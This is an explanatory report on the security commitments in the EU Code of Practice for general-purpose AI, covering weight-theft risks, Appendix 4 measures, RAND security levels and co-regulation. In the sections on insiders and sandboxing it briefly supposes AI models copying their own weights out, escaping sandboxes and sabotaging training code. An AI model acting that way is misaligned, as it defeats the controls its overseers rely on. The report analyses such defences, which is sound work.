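# The security commitments in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: co-regulation of frontier developers

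## What is the Code of Practice, and in what sense is it co-regulation?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. It gives them one way to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, with one chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, and part of it covers protecting those models from cyberattack and theft.

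A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts little by little during training until the model gives useful output. Engineers call these numbers model weights; the Code uses the word "parameters". Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, but the finished weights are stored as a file. A thief with a network connection and some storage could copy that file and run the model on their own machines.

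A developer whose model weights are stolen loses more than the money it spent on training. A company that serves its model over the internet can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a stolen copy. A thief with modest resources can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses anything, and the developer cannot get the file back. Much of what a company does to make its model safe therefore depends on keeping the weights from being stolen.

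### The duty in Article 55

The AI Act imposes a security duty only for general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". Article 3(65), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, ties that risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread through products built on the model.

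Nobody can directly observe whether a model meets this definition, so the Act uses a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In July 2025, CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above that threshold. CSET puts the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all a hundred times lower, at 10^23. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, but a company knows the figure before training ends, unlike the model's capabilities. A provider (the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market) may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model that falls below 10^25.

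*Article 55* of the Act places four obligations on providers of models in this class. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and, under point (d), "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Point (d) is the entire binding rule on security, and it covers physical intrusion into a data centre as well as remote hacking. Two recitals in the Act's preamble, which guide interpretation but create no duties, add some detail. Under *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's text, the duty holds whether a provider offers the model on its own or inside another product. Under *Recital 115*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, protection should cover both the model and its infrastructure.

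The article does not define "adequate". Lawmakers had reason to keep it short, since a list of technical controls written in 2024 would have become outdated, but a company cannot tell from the statute whether its security is good enough. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply that detail.

### From one line of law to a Code

Codes of practice for AI models were a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models, and neither the Council nor the Parliament proposed codes when they first responded to ChatGPT. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated a paper that opposed untested norms for such models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Codes of practice appeared in the text during the closed negotiations that followed, and "mandatory self-regulation" describes them fairly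 well.

Under Article 56 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates the drafting. It may invite providers to take part, while civil society, academics, other companies and independent experts "support" the process. For this first Code the AI Office went further than the article suggests and had outside experts write the text. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Nine of them produced the Safety and Security chapter. Their chairs were Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose group covered technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They went through three public drafts between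 November 2024 and March 2025. Unlike a standards committee, the chairs did not have to seek consensus and could keep a rule that many participants disliked.

Until July 2026 the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, each assessed whether a finished code covered the obligations in the Act. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the Commission could then approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it "general validity" across the Union. Commentators disagreed about which step counted as approval. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in its *EU AI Act*, treated the endorsement of August 2025 as conferring general validity, although on the Commission's account only an implementing act did so.

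The legislature has since removed the second step. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 56(6) with effect from 27 July 2026. The Commission now makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", publishes it, and must keep checking whether the codes achieve their objectives. Recital 41 of the regulation gives the reason: codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so they do not need an implementing act. Providers may rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. (For that reliance the recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2). Article 54 deals with authorised representatives, so the second reference is almost certainly a slip for Article 55(2).)

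### What a provider gains by relying on it

Article 55(2) lets a provider of a model with systemic risk rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with all four obligations. A signatory can point to a published set of measures instead of defining "adequate" itself, and the AI Office can concentrate on whether the company carries out those measures. For security, they begin with a statement of the attackers the signatory intends to withstand.

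The benefit is limited, because *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in its first objective that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could in principle follow every measure and still fail to comply with Article 55. The Code is also not legally binding, so departing from one of its measures does not in itself breach the Act, although the company would have to explain the departure.

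Complying with a harmonised standard would give a provider more than following the Code does, because it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator must start by assuming that the provider meets the obligations the standard covers. European standardisation bodies write such standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not requested one for these obligations when the Code came into use. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on codes only "until a harmonised standard is published". Some early commentary blurred the difference between codes and standards. CSET named the "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign the Code, but the Act attaches that presumption to standards, and the 2026 recital now explicitly rules it out for codes.

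Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duty applies equally to companies that refuse. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which according to Latham & Watkins requires them to explain to the AI Office how their own measures satisfy the Act. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and may send other companies more requests for information. It may also count commitments made under a code in a company's favour when setting a fine. No rule treats refusing to sign as an offence, but a company that refuses loses some convenience and goodwill and will find it harder to show that it complies.

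Article 56 also gives the Commission a fallback power. If no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, or if the reviewers had found it inadequate, the Commission could have adopted its own "common rules" for the obligations by implementing act, and these would have bound every provider. The 2026 amendment did not change this provision. The power is dormant because the Code passed its assessment, although a later finding that the Code had become inadequate would arguably revive it.

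### The timetable

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for a finished code, which the drafters missed |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission published the final Code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 began to apply, at once for models released from this day on |
| 27 July 2026 | The new version of Article 56(6) took effect |
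| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gained its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate one day before the rules applied. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the finding covered twelve commitments across the Code's three chapters, including the cybersecurity measures that correspond to Article 55(1)(d).

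For the following year, the duty applied to providers of new models, but the AI Office could not fine them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. The longer delay for older models probably matters less for security than for the other obligations, because a company tends to keep old and new weights on the same infrastructure and can hardly protect them to different standards.

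### Self-regulation, co-regulation and the threat behind them

In 2003 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on definitions of self-regulation and co-regulation that are still useful, although a newer agreement has replaced theirs. They described self-regulation as companies, trade unions or associations adopting common guidelines for themselves, and gave codes of practice as an example. In co-regulation, as they defined it, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field with achieving them.

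Despite its name, the Code of Practice is a form of co-regulation. The legislature set the aim in Article 55, experts and industry worked out the means, and a public authority assesses the text and enforces the underlying duty. The Code still contains a good deal of self-regulation. Companies choose whether to sign, and each signatory writes its own Safety and Security Framework, the standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk. Each signatory also decides which attackers its security should stop. Samwald and colleagues add in a recital that a provider deserves recognition if it achieves equal or better security by other, more efficient means.

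The state had a larger role in writing the Code, though, than it does in most co-regulation. Under the EU's data protection law, associations of companies draw up their own codes and submit them to a regulator for approval. Here the regulator chose who wrote the Code, ran the consultations and gave legal advice on the drafts. In the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, signatories also accept that AI Office guidance governs how to read it. Providers had privileged access, including their own workshops, but they did not control the text.

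Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes a similar arrangement called enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes rules for its own operations, the state approves them, and breaking them becomes punishable. A signatory to the Code likewise writes its own Framework, but it sends the Framework to the AI Office without needing approval, and the offence is still a breach of the Act, not of the Framework.

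Political scientists often explain why companies take on commitments that no law requires by pointing to the "shadow of hierarchy", the pressure that a credible threat of binding rules puts on voluntary agreement. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), studied the European plastics and paper industries and traced their voluntary commitments to the prospect of legislation that the companies expected to be more costly. On this account, companies have less reason to keep making such commitments as the prospect of legislation fades.

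The Code has two such shadows. The first was the Commission's power, before August 2025, to impose common rules on providers if the drafting failed. That threat closely matches the 2008 cases, and it had largely served its purpose by the time the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate. The second is the Act itself. A plastics manufacturer that broke its voluntary pledge in the early 2000s risked a future law, whereas an AI developer that ignores the Code must still provide adequate security under an existing one. Signing therefore determines only how the developer will prove compliance, because it must comply either way. The 2026 amendment reduced the pressure slightly by removing the possibility of giving the Code general validity. On one reading, general validity would have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused it.

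Ayres and Braithwaite also supplied the standard model of how a regulator should use its sanctions, the enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases end. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal penalties and, at the narrow top, the suspension or loss of a licence. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when it does cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the severe sanctions at the top make persuasion work, because companies listen to a regulator that could close them down.

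The AI Office has announced a very similar approach. In explaining what would change on 2 August 2026, the European Commission (2026) called technical dialogue with providers "a first tool of choice" and said that the Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Those powers range from demands for information to fines and the withdrawal of a model. The Commission set out no fixed order among them, which leaves the Office a good deal of discretion over which to use.

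The enforcement pyramid fits security less well in one respect. Ayres and Braithwaite drew many of their examples from industries such as mining and nursing homes, where an inspector can often find a hazard and order its repair before the worst happens, and where closing a site stops the harm. Withdrawing a model from the European market does nothing about a copy that a thief already holds, so the conversations at the base of the pyramid have to succeed before a theft.

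## What must a signatory do to protect its models?

Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter sets out what signatories promise to do to prevent model theft. It contains a general promise, an exemption, two measures and an appendix with 25 security objectives. Any company's security team would recognise most of the objectives. The harder questions are what "appropriate", "unreleased" and "inferior" mean, because these words determine how much a signatory has to do and for which models.

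Signatories did not have to implement every commitment at once. The European Commission said that, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office would treat those that had not yet done so as acting in good faith.

### The risks that Commitment 6 covers

Samwald and colleagues name three events signatories must guard against: unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft. The glossary doesn't define these terms, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough. Unauthorised release means putting the weights where anyone can download them. Unauthorised access means an outsider uses or alters the model where it is, for instance by running an internal version without safety filters. Model theft means an outsider takes a copy.

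The commitment applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before launch, according to a recital to the chapter. Early protection matters because a thief can copy a model from a training cluster months before the public hears of it.

Signatories promise enough protection to keep the systemic risk from theft "acceptable", which Commitment 4 leaves each company to define, rather than to prevent every theft. A signatory's Framework divides each risk into tiers according to what a model can do, and describes in general terms the security that each tier requires. A model might enter a higher tier, for example, once it can give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. A signatory must include a safety margin in case attackers get around its defences. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so on paper, poor security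 is a reason to hold a model back.

The commitment ends when the weights become publicly available for download or when the company securely deletes them. A model that has been taken off the market but kept in an archive still needs protection. The text does not specify who has to make the weights public, so, read literally, the commitment would also end if a thief posted them online. There would be little left to protect in that case, but any other models on the same systems would still need protection.

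### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to define a Security Goal stating which attackers its security is meant to withstand. A company needs to decide this before it can choose sensible measures, because defences that stop an amateur may not stop a professional team. The goal has to cover non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". The measure introduces this list with "including", which the glossary treats as setting a minimum, so a company may add attackers but may not drop the ones named.

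Samwald and colleagues define the outside attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on an attack. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. A well-organised criminal gang would fit this description. The glossary does not list the other attackers a company should expect, so it is unclear from the text whether a signatory must also plan for a foreign intelligence service. RAND, an American research institute, ranks attackers of this kind on a five-step scale, and the drafters mention its report as guidance that signatories can use to explain how their measures meet the goal.

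The definition of insiders is wider than usual. It covers senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who get themselves hired. It also covers AI models, which could copy their own weights out of the systems meant to hold them (self-exfiltration), and accidental leaks. A company must therefore plan for its own models and mistakes as well.

The goal must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. If a company expects its next model to be much better at hacking, it should plan for the thieves that such a model would attract. Otherwise it may finish training the model before its security is ready, because installing new hardware and hiring vetted staff take time.

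### Stages, substitutes and the word "appropriate"

Measure 6.2 commits a signatory to security mitigations that meet its Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. "Including" sets a minimum, so the Appendix 4 mitigations may not be enough. If a signatory's Security Goal covers an attacker that those mitigations could not stop, the signatory has committed to doing more.

Each item in the appendix pairs an objective with a concrete measure, labelled "(a)". For example, one objective is to reduce the risk of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks staff into handing over access, and the measure is to filter suspicious emails. A signatory may replace the measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its Model Report to the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues give a company's organisation and digital infrastructure as examples of reasons for a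 substitute. They do not mention cost, but their list of reasons is open, so the main requirement is that the substitute achieves the objective.

A signatory may also introduce the measures in stages as its models become more capable, since a small model early in training needs less protection than a finished frontier model. Measure 6.2 ties the stages to capability and sets no dates, so the company has to know how capable its model is becoming. The Framework helps because it includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. If that estimate is too late, the company could have the model before the measures to protect it are in place.

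The chapter uses the word "appropriate" throughout, and the glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Expense or inconvenience does not make a measure inappropriate, but a company can leave out a measure that would add nothing to its protection.

"Best practice" means the methods that AI providers accept as the best available. This definition is somewhat circular, since the companies that follow the standard also set it. If all of them neglected some protection, it would not count as best practice. The drafters partly guard against this by recognising in a recital that signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, which is defined as going beyond best practice. A company may use less advanced methods if these conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

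Small companies get simpler terms in several parts of the chapter, such as shorter Model Reports. Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 contain no such reductions, and the glossary defines the same attackers for companies of every size. To get simpler security terms, a small company would have to rely on the general recital that allows simplified compliance where proportionate.

### Which weights are "unreleased"?

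Two parts of Appendix 4, including the strongest protections for the weights, apply to "unreleased model parameters". The glossary does not define "unreleased", and a reader could easily take the phrase to mean the weights of models that a company has not yet launched. In that case, the requirement to encrypt the weights would end on the day the model launched.

The European Commission does not appear to have published guidance on how to interpret Commitment 6. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which deals with who in a company is responsible for managing risk. The report uses the usual methods of EU law: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. The same methods work for interpreting "unreleased".

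"Unreleased" describes the parameters, not the model. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet has released a model but still keeps the weights on its own servers. The surrounding text supports this reading, since the commitment applies until the weights are publicly available for download, and one part of the appendix protects unreleased parameters "while in use". The Code also uses a separate phrase for a launch, "placing on the market". However, Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, refers to a model's "release and distribution strategy" and gives gradual access for vetted users as an example, so the Code does not always reserve "release" for published weights.

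The rule's purpose supports the same reading as its wording, because a theft of the weights the day after launch can do as much damage as one the day before. "Unreleased" therefore almost certainly means weights that the public cannot download, including those that a company lets a cloud partner or large customer run on its own machines.

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that the Code is officially available only in English. Lawyers therefore cannot check this conclusion against other official language versions, as they could for most EU legislation.

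The Signatory Taskforce, a group that the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs, could give guidance on such questions. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Taskforce's job is to help ensure that the Code is applied coherently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the July 2026 meeting covered monitoring models after launch, how companies may respond to less careful competitors, and copyright. The summary does not mention security measures.

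### Protecting the network and the weights

Appendix 4.1 covers general security measures that any careful company would take. Signatories restrict the sharing of devices and accounts, enforce strong passwords and require a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. They use the 802.1x standard, which requires a device to identify itself before joining the network. They also adopt a "zero trust" design, in which the system checks every request, even one from inside the office. They secure both Wi-Fi and cabled networks and keep guests on a separate network. They also filter email, set rules for USB sticks and other removable media, and update software regularly. These basic measures matter because a thief who can get in with an employee's password doesn't need a more sophisticated attack.

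Appendix 4.2 covers model weights and first requires a company to keep a registry of every device and location where it stores them. Without a registry, the company could lose track of copies and fail to protect them, because normal work creates many. Training programs save snapshots, engineers make backups, and each group of servers that answers customers needs its own copy. The company must also control access to every device that stores weights and receive an alert when somebody copies them to a device it does not manage.

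The next measure is encryption, which scrambles the file so that only someone with the right key can read it. The appendix requires at least 256-bit security, which allows so many possible keys that no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. An attacker will therefore look for the key instead, so the appendix also requires companies to store keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip inside a computer. A TPM can refuse to release a key if someone has tampered with the computer's startup software, and a thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read it.

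Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Appendix 4.2 therefore allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This prevents readable copies from accumulating on disks.

While the model is running, a malicious administrator or malware could still read the weights from that memory. Confidential computing prevents this with special hardware. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that neither the administrator nor the rest of the machine can read. Before anyone sends a key to the machine, the hardware also produces a signed statement of what software is running inside the protected area, a step called attestation.

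Under the last measure in Appendix 4.2, companies allow only staff who need to be there into data centres and other sensitive places, and regularly inspect these sites for intruders and unknown devices.

### Interfaces and insiders

People and programs reach the weights through software interfaces, such as those in the program that answers customers' questions and the tools researchers use to study or retrain a model. Under Appendix 4.3, a company explicitly authorises each person and program that needs access and reviews these permissions at least every six months. It also has its security team review the interface software for weaknesses, or runs automated checks as strict as those for its other sensitive code.

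Companies must also harden these interfaces. Samwald and colleagues give the example of output rate limiting, which caps how much data can leave through an interface in a given time. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 100 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed throughout. The cap works because weights are very large compared with the text a model normally sends out. Some researchers need direct access without such limits, and the appendix only tells companies to limit the number of these researchers, without suggesting a figure.

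Under Appendix 4.4, signatories carry out background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, or the systems that control access to them. They also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories agree to give independent evaluators deep access to their models, subject to the same rule on background checks. More outside scrutiny means more people near the weights, so the chapter requires security measures for the evaluations as well.

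For models that might copy themselves, the Code lists sandboxing as the measure. A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. A common type is the virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A model that runs its own code in a virtual machine can damage the simulated computer but should not be able to reach the real one's files or network. But a sandbox's security depends on how it is configured, and a capable model could find a flaw that the engineers missed.

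Appendix 4.4 also covers sabotage of a model's training and use, including by other models. The only measure it lists for this is checking the training data for signs of tampering. That would catch someone who slips harmful examples into the data, but not a model that writes subtly faulty training code. To meet the objective, a company that relies on AI models for programming would need further controls that the appendix does not mention, such as human review of the code.

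### Checking that the measures work

Under Appendix 4.5, signatories promise to test their own defences. An outside firm reviews the company's security if the company's expertise is inadequate. Red teams, groups of friendly attackers, try to break into its networks and buildings. The company pays bug bounties to members of the public who report flaws in its public-facing systems. It also conducts "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the chapter does not explain. Such a test might involve offering an employee a fake bribe to see whether they report it.

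Signatories also provide a secure channel for outsiders to report problems. They install software that monitors devices or network traffic for suspicious activity, and a security team responds to its alerts.

The drafters qualified five of the 25 measures in the appendix with "as appropriate" and left the others without a qualifier.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objectives | Measures qualified by "as appropriate" |
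|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | 4 | None |
| 4.2 Unreleased weights | 6 | Encryption in storage and transit; confidential computing |
| 4.3 Interfaces | 4 | None |
| 4.4 Insider threats | 4 | None |
| 4.5 Assurance | 7 | Outside reviews; red-teaming; bug bounties |

The qualified measures are among the most important. Confidential computing is probably the most technically demanding item in the appendix, and outside reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties are the most likely to reveal that a company's security is worse than it believes. The outside review is further limited to cases where internal expertise is inadequate. The company is the first judge of that, and a team that lacks expertise may not realise it.

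Companies must ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". This wording is confusing because "as appropriate" seems to allow exceptions that "always" rules out. The most sensible reading is that encryption is the rule and a company needs a good reason for any exception.

Companies also have leeway on the 20 measures without a qualifier. They can replace any of them with an equivalent, and the drafters often use words such as "regular" and "periodic" instead of setting an interval. The only firm numbers in the appendix are the 256 bits for encryption and the six months for reviewing permissions. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may arrange updates.

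### An example with three data centres

A hypothetical provider trains a model in one data centre and serves customers from two others. It owns the training site and one of the serving sites, and rents the other from a cloud company.

The provider starts with its Security Goal, which has to cover threats from the ten-person team with EUR 1 million and from its own insiders. It expects its next model to be much better at finding software flaws, which would make the weights more valuable to criminals, so it adds a group with a budget of EUR 10 million.

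The provider then draws up its registry of weights. It finds training snapshots at the first site, working copies at the other two, a backup that nobody has checked for a year, and a copy on an engineer's personal workstation. It deletes the workstation copy, records the rest, and sets up an alert for any further copying to devices it does not manage.

The cloud company controls the TPMs in the servers at the rented site, and the provider cannot use them for its own keys. The provider must therefore replace the listed measure with another that has the same objective, which is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights in transport and in storage.

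The provider keeps the keys at its own site in hardware security modules, which are separate, tamper-resistant devices for holding keys. A module releases a key only to a server that has proved its identity and the state of its software. A thief who steals a disk from the rented site cannot read it, because the key is not there. This substitute is weaker than a TPM in one respect, because the key has to travel between two sites. The provider therefore encrypts that connection, records every release of a key and makes sure it can cut off the rented site at once.

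The provider explains in its Model Report what it changed and why the result still achieves the objective. A clause in the rental contract forbidding the cloud company's staff to open the disks would not be enough, because the objective is prevention and the clause only lets the provider sue afterwards. Extra guards at the rented site would not be enough either. They would help with physical access, a separate objective, but would not protect weights moving between the sites.

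The provider also has to decide where confidential computing is appropriate. At its own sites, it could argue that vetted staff and strict access rules are enough for the current model, but it would have to explain why insiders, whom its Security Goal covers, could not read the weights from memory. This argument is much weaker at the rented site, where another company's administrators control the machines. If the servers there do not support confidential computing, the provider may have to keep its most capable model off them until it finds an equally effective alternative.

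### When an open model overtakes a protected one

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. How long the commitment applies to a model therefore depends on how quickly open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the frontier.

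Suppose a provider launches the world's best model in January. If open models trail the frontier by four months, one would match it around the beginning of May. The exemption requires the provider's model to be inferior to an open one, so the commitment would lapse a little later, once an open model was clearly better. A provider whose January model was already more than four months behind the frontier might be exempt from the day of launch. The commitment thus mostly affects the few companies at the front. If one of them launches a better model every two months, two or three of its models will be covered at any time, and they will probably share infrastructure with its older, exempt models.

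The exemption can also apply early in a model's life. According to the glossary, a comparison between models under Commitment 6 refers to a single version of each, so a snapshot from the first weeks of training is usually exempt because it is weaker than the best open model. Once the model overtakes the open one, the company has to protect it. The company can detect this only by testing the model during training. Signatories have agreed to run simple tests at chosen points in training, though not specifically for this purpose. An old model can also lose its exemption if the company trains it further and the new version overtakes the open ones.

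The gap can also change suddenly. If any developer published the weights of a model at the frontier, the commitment would lapse for nearly every model of every signatory, even if that developer had not signed the Code and did no business in Europe.

Samwald and colleagues do not define "inferior", which matters most for a specialised model. A model could be worse than the best open model at mathematics, writing and general knowledge, but better than any other at finding security flaws in software. If "inferior" means worse on average, this model would be exempt. The average is a poor test because a thief would still gain a capability that nobody can download, in a field that the chapter lists as a systemic risk.

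A stricter reading would require the model to be worse than a single open model in every respect. The wording gives some support to this, since it compares "capabilities" in the plural with those of "at least one model". A company could not then argue that its model is worse than one open model at biology and worse than a different one at hacking. Taken literally, though, this reading has odd results, since a model would keep its protection merely for writing slightly better Portuguese poetry than its open rivals.

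The most sensible test lies between the two and compares only the capabilities that bear on systemic risk. The chapter names four such risks for every signatory to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A model would be inferior if a single open model was better in all of these areas. This fits the recital under which signatories interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It also matches Appendix 2, where the drafters explain when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. They compare the models risk by risk, require benchmark scores no higher than the older model's and add a safety margin for uncertainty. They did not extend these rules to Commitment 6, but a careful company could borrow them.

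The result of the comparison also depends on which version of its model the company tests. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests might score below an open model on hacking tasks because it declines to answer, but those refusals would not stop a thief who retrained a stolen copy. A fair comparison would test the model with its refusals removed, as the chapter already requires for the tests behind a company's risk assessment.

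It is unclear whether a company that relies on the exemption from Commitment 6 must tell the AI Office why. Signatories that treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" must justify this in the Model Report, but the Code has no matching requirement for the exemption. The company must still record its key decisions on risk and show these records to the AI Office on request.

The exemption also exists only in the Code, and the duty in Article 55 still applies to a model that a free alternative has overtaken. Because the Code passed its assessment with the exemption included, the AI Office would probably accept light protection for a model that is worse than an open one in every relevant way. A company that dropped protection for the model that specialises in hacking because of an average score would be in a much weaker position.

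## How strong is that protection, and who settled its level?

Above a fixed minimum, Measure 6.1 lets each signatory decide which attackers its security should withstand, so the strength of Commitment 6 depends on that choice. Security specialists usually compare such choices on RAND's five-level scale. An earlier draft of the Code required a specific level on that scale, but the final text does not.

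### Five levels of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on which attackers a system could probably stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking a password to a military takeover of the building, and had the experts score how feasible each was for attackers of different strength. They generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks.

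| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups; well-resourced terrorists; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
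| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading state that has made this theft a priority |

The steps between the upper levels are large. RAND describes the outside attacker at SL3 as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. At SL4, the attacker is about a hundred people working for a year with $10 million and the resources of a state. At SL5, it is about a thousand people working for several years with up to $1 billion.

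Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly good industry practice, applied everywhere and without gaps. It does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, designers must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or knowledge of an unpatched software flaw. SL3 therefore allows only a few people to use the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard, and it requires two independent layers of defence in case one fails. SL4 adds isolated storage, hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, and a ban on bringing devices near the machines. Work on a standard for the top level has only begun, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is its first revision.

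### Where the Code falls on the scale

The final text names no RAND security level, but the minimum set of attackers it requires developers to protect against comes from RAND's SL3. The Code's glossary describes a ten-person team with a budget of a million euros, which matches RAND's SL3 outside attacker except that RAND gives the budget in dollars. The Code also includes insiders, who are the other half of RAND's SL3 group.

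The measures listed in Appendix 4 do not quite reach the same level. They come from different levels of RAND's scale: multi-factor authentication from SL1, bug bounties from SL2, hardened interfaces from SL3 and confidential computing from SL4. The list omits several things that RAND expects at SL3, including two independent layers of defence, approval by more than one person for sensitive access to the weights, decoy systems that expose intruders, and security checks on suppliers. RAND also requires outside reviews from SL2 upwards, whereas the Code requires them only where a company's own expertise is inadequate.

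A signatory could therefore carry out every item in the appendix and still fall some way short of SL3. On paper, the duty to meet the Security Goal closes this gap, because a signatory that did only what the appendix lists would have to explain how it expects to hold off the ten professionals.

### Should the minimum include intelligence services?

Because the Code does not define "other expected threat actors", each company in practice decides whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service.

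There are decent reasons for not including such services in the minimum. Nobody has a reliable way to keep them out. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed much more about the strongest ones. RAND also lists US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. If no signatory could meet the minimum, companies would have either refused to sign or claimed more in their Model Reports than they could deliver. The minimum would also have applied to every company above the compute threshold. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but warned in their opening statement to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

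The cost argument is weaker than it first appears, because Commitment 6 exempts any model that an openly downloadable one has overtaken. Every model it still covers is better, in some respect that matters, than anything a foreign state could download for free, so these are the models a state would want to steal.

Defences against criminals also leave known gaps. RAND found eight ways of stealing weights that are probably out of reach for every attacker SL3 is meant to stop but feasible for state operations. The sum of money in the Code's definition is a poor measure of what state attackers can do, because an intelligence service that already has the tools and infrastructure may spend very little on an attack that would cost a criminal gang tens of millions.

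When a model is stolen, the company loses its investment and some reputation, but the public bears most of the harm if the thief uses the model to build weapons or attack hospitals. A company left to itself will therefore tend to buy less security than the public would want. RAND similarly warns that if the decision is left to one firm's security team, that team's peculiar view of the threat could have consequences far outside the firm. CSET notes that signatories fix their acceptable levels of risk in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a launch. This helps only if the original levels were right.

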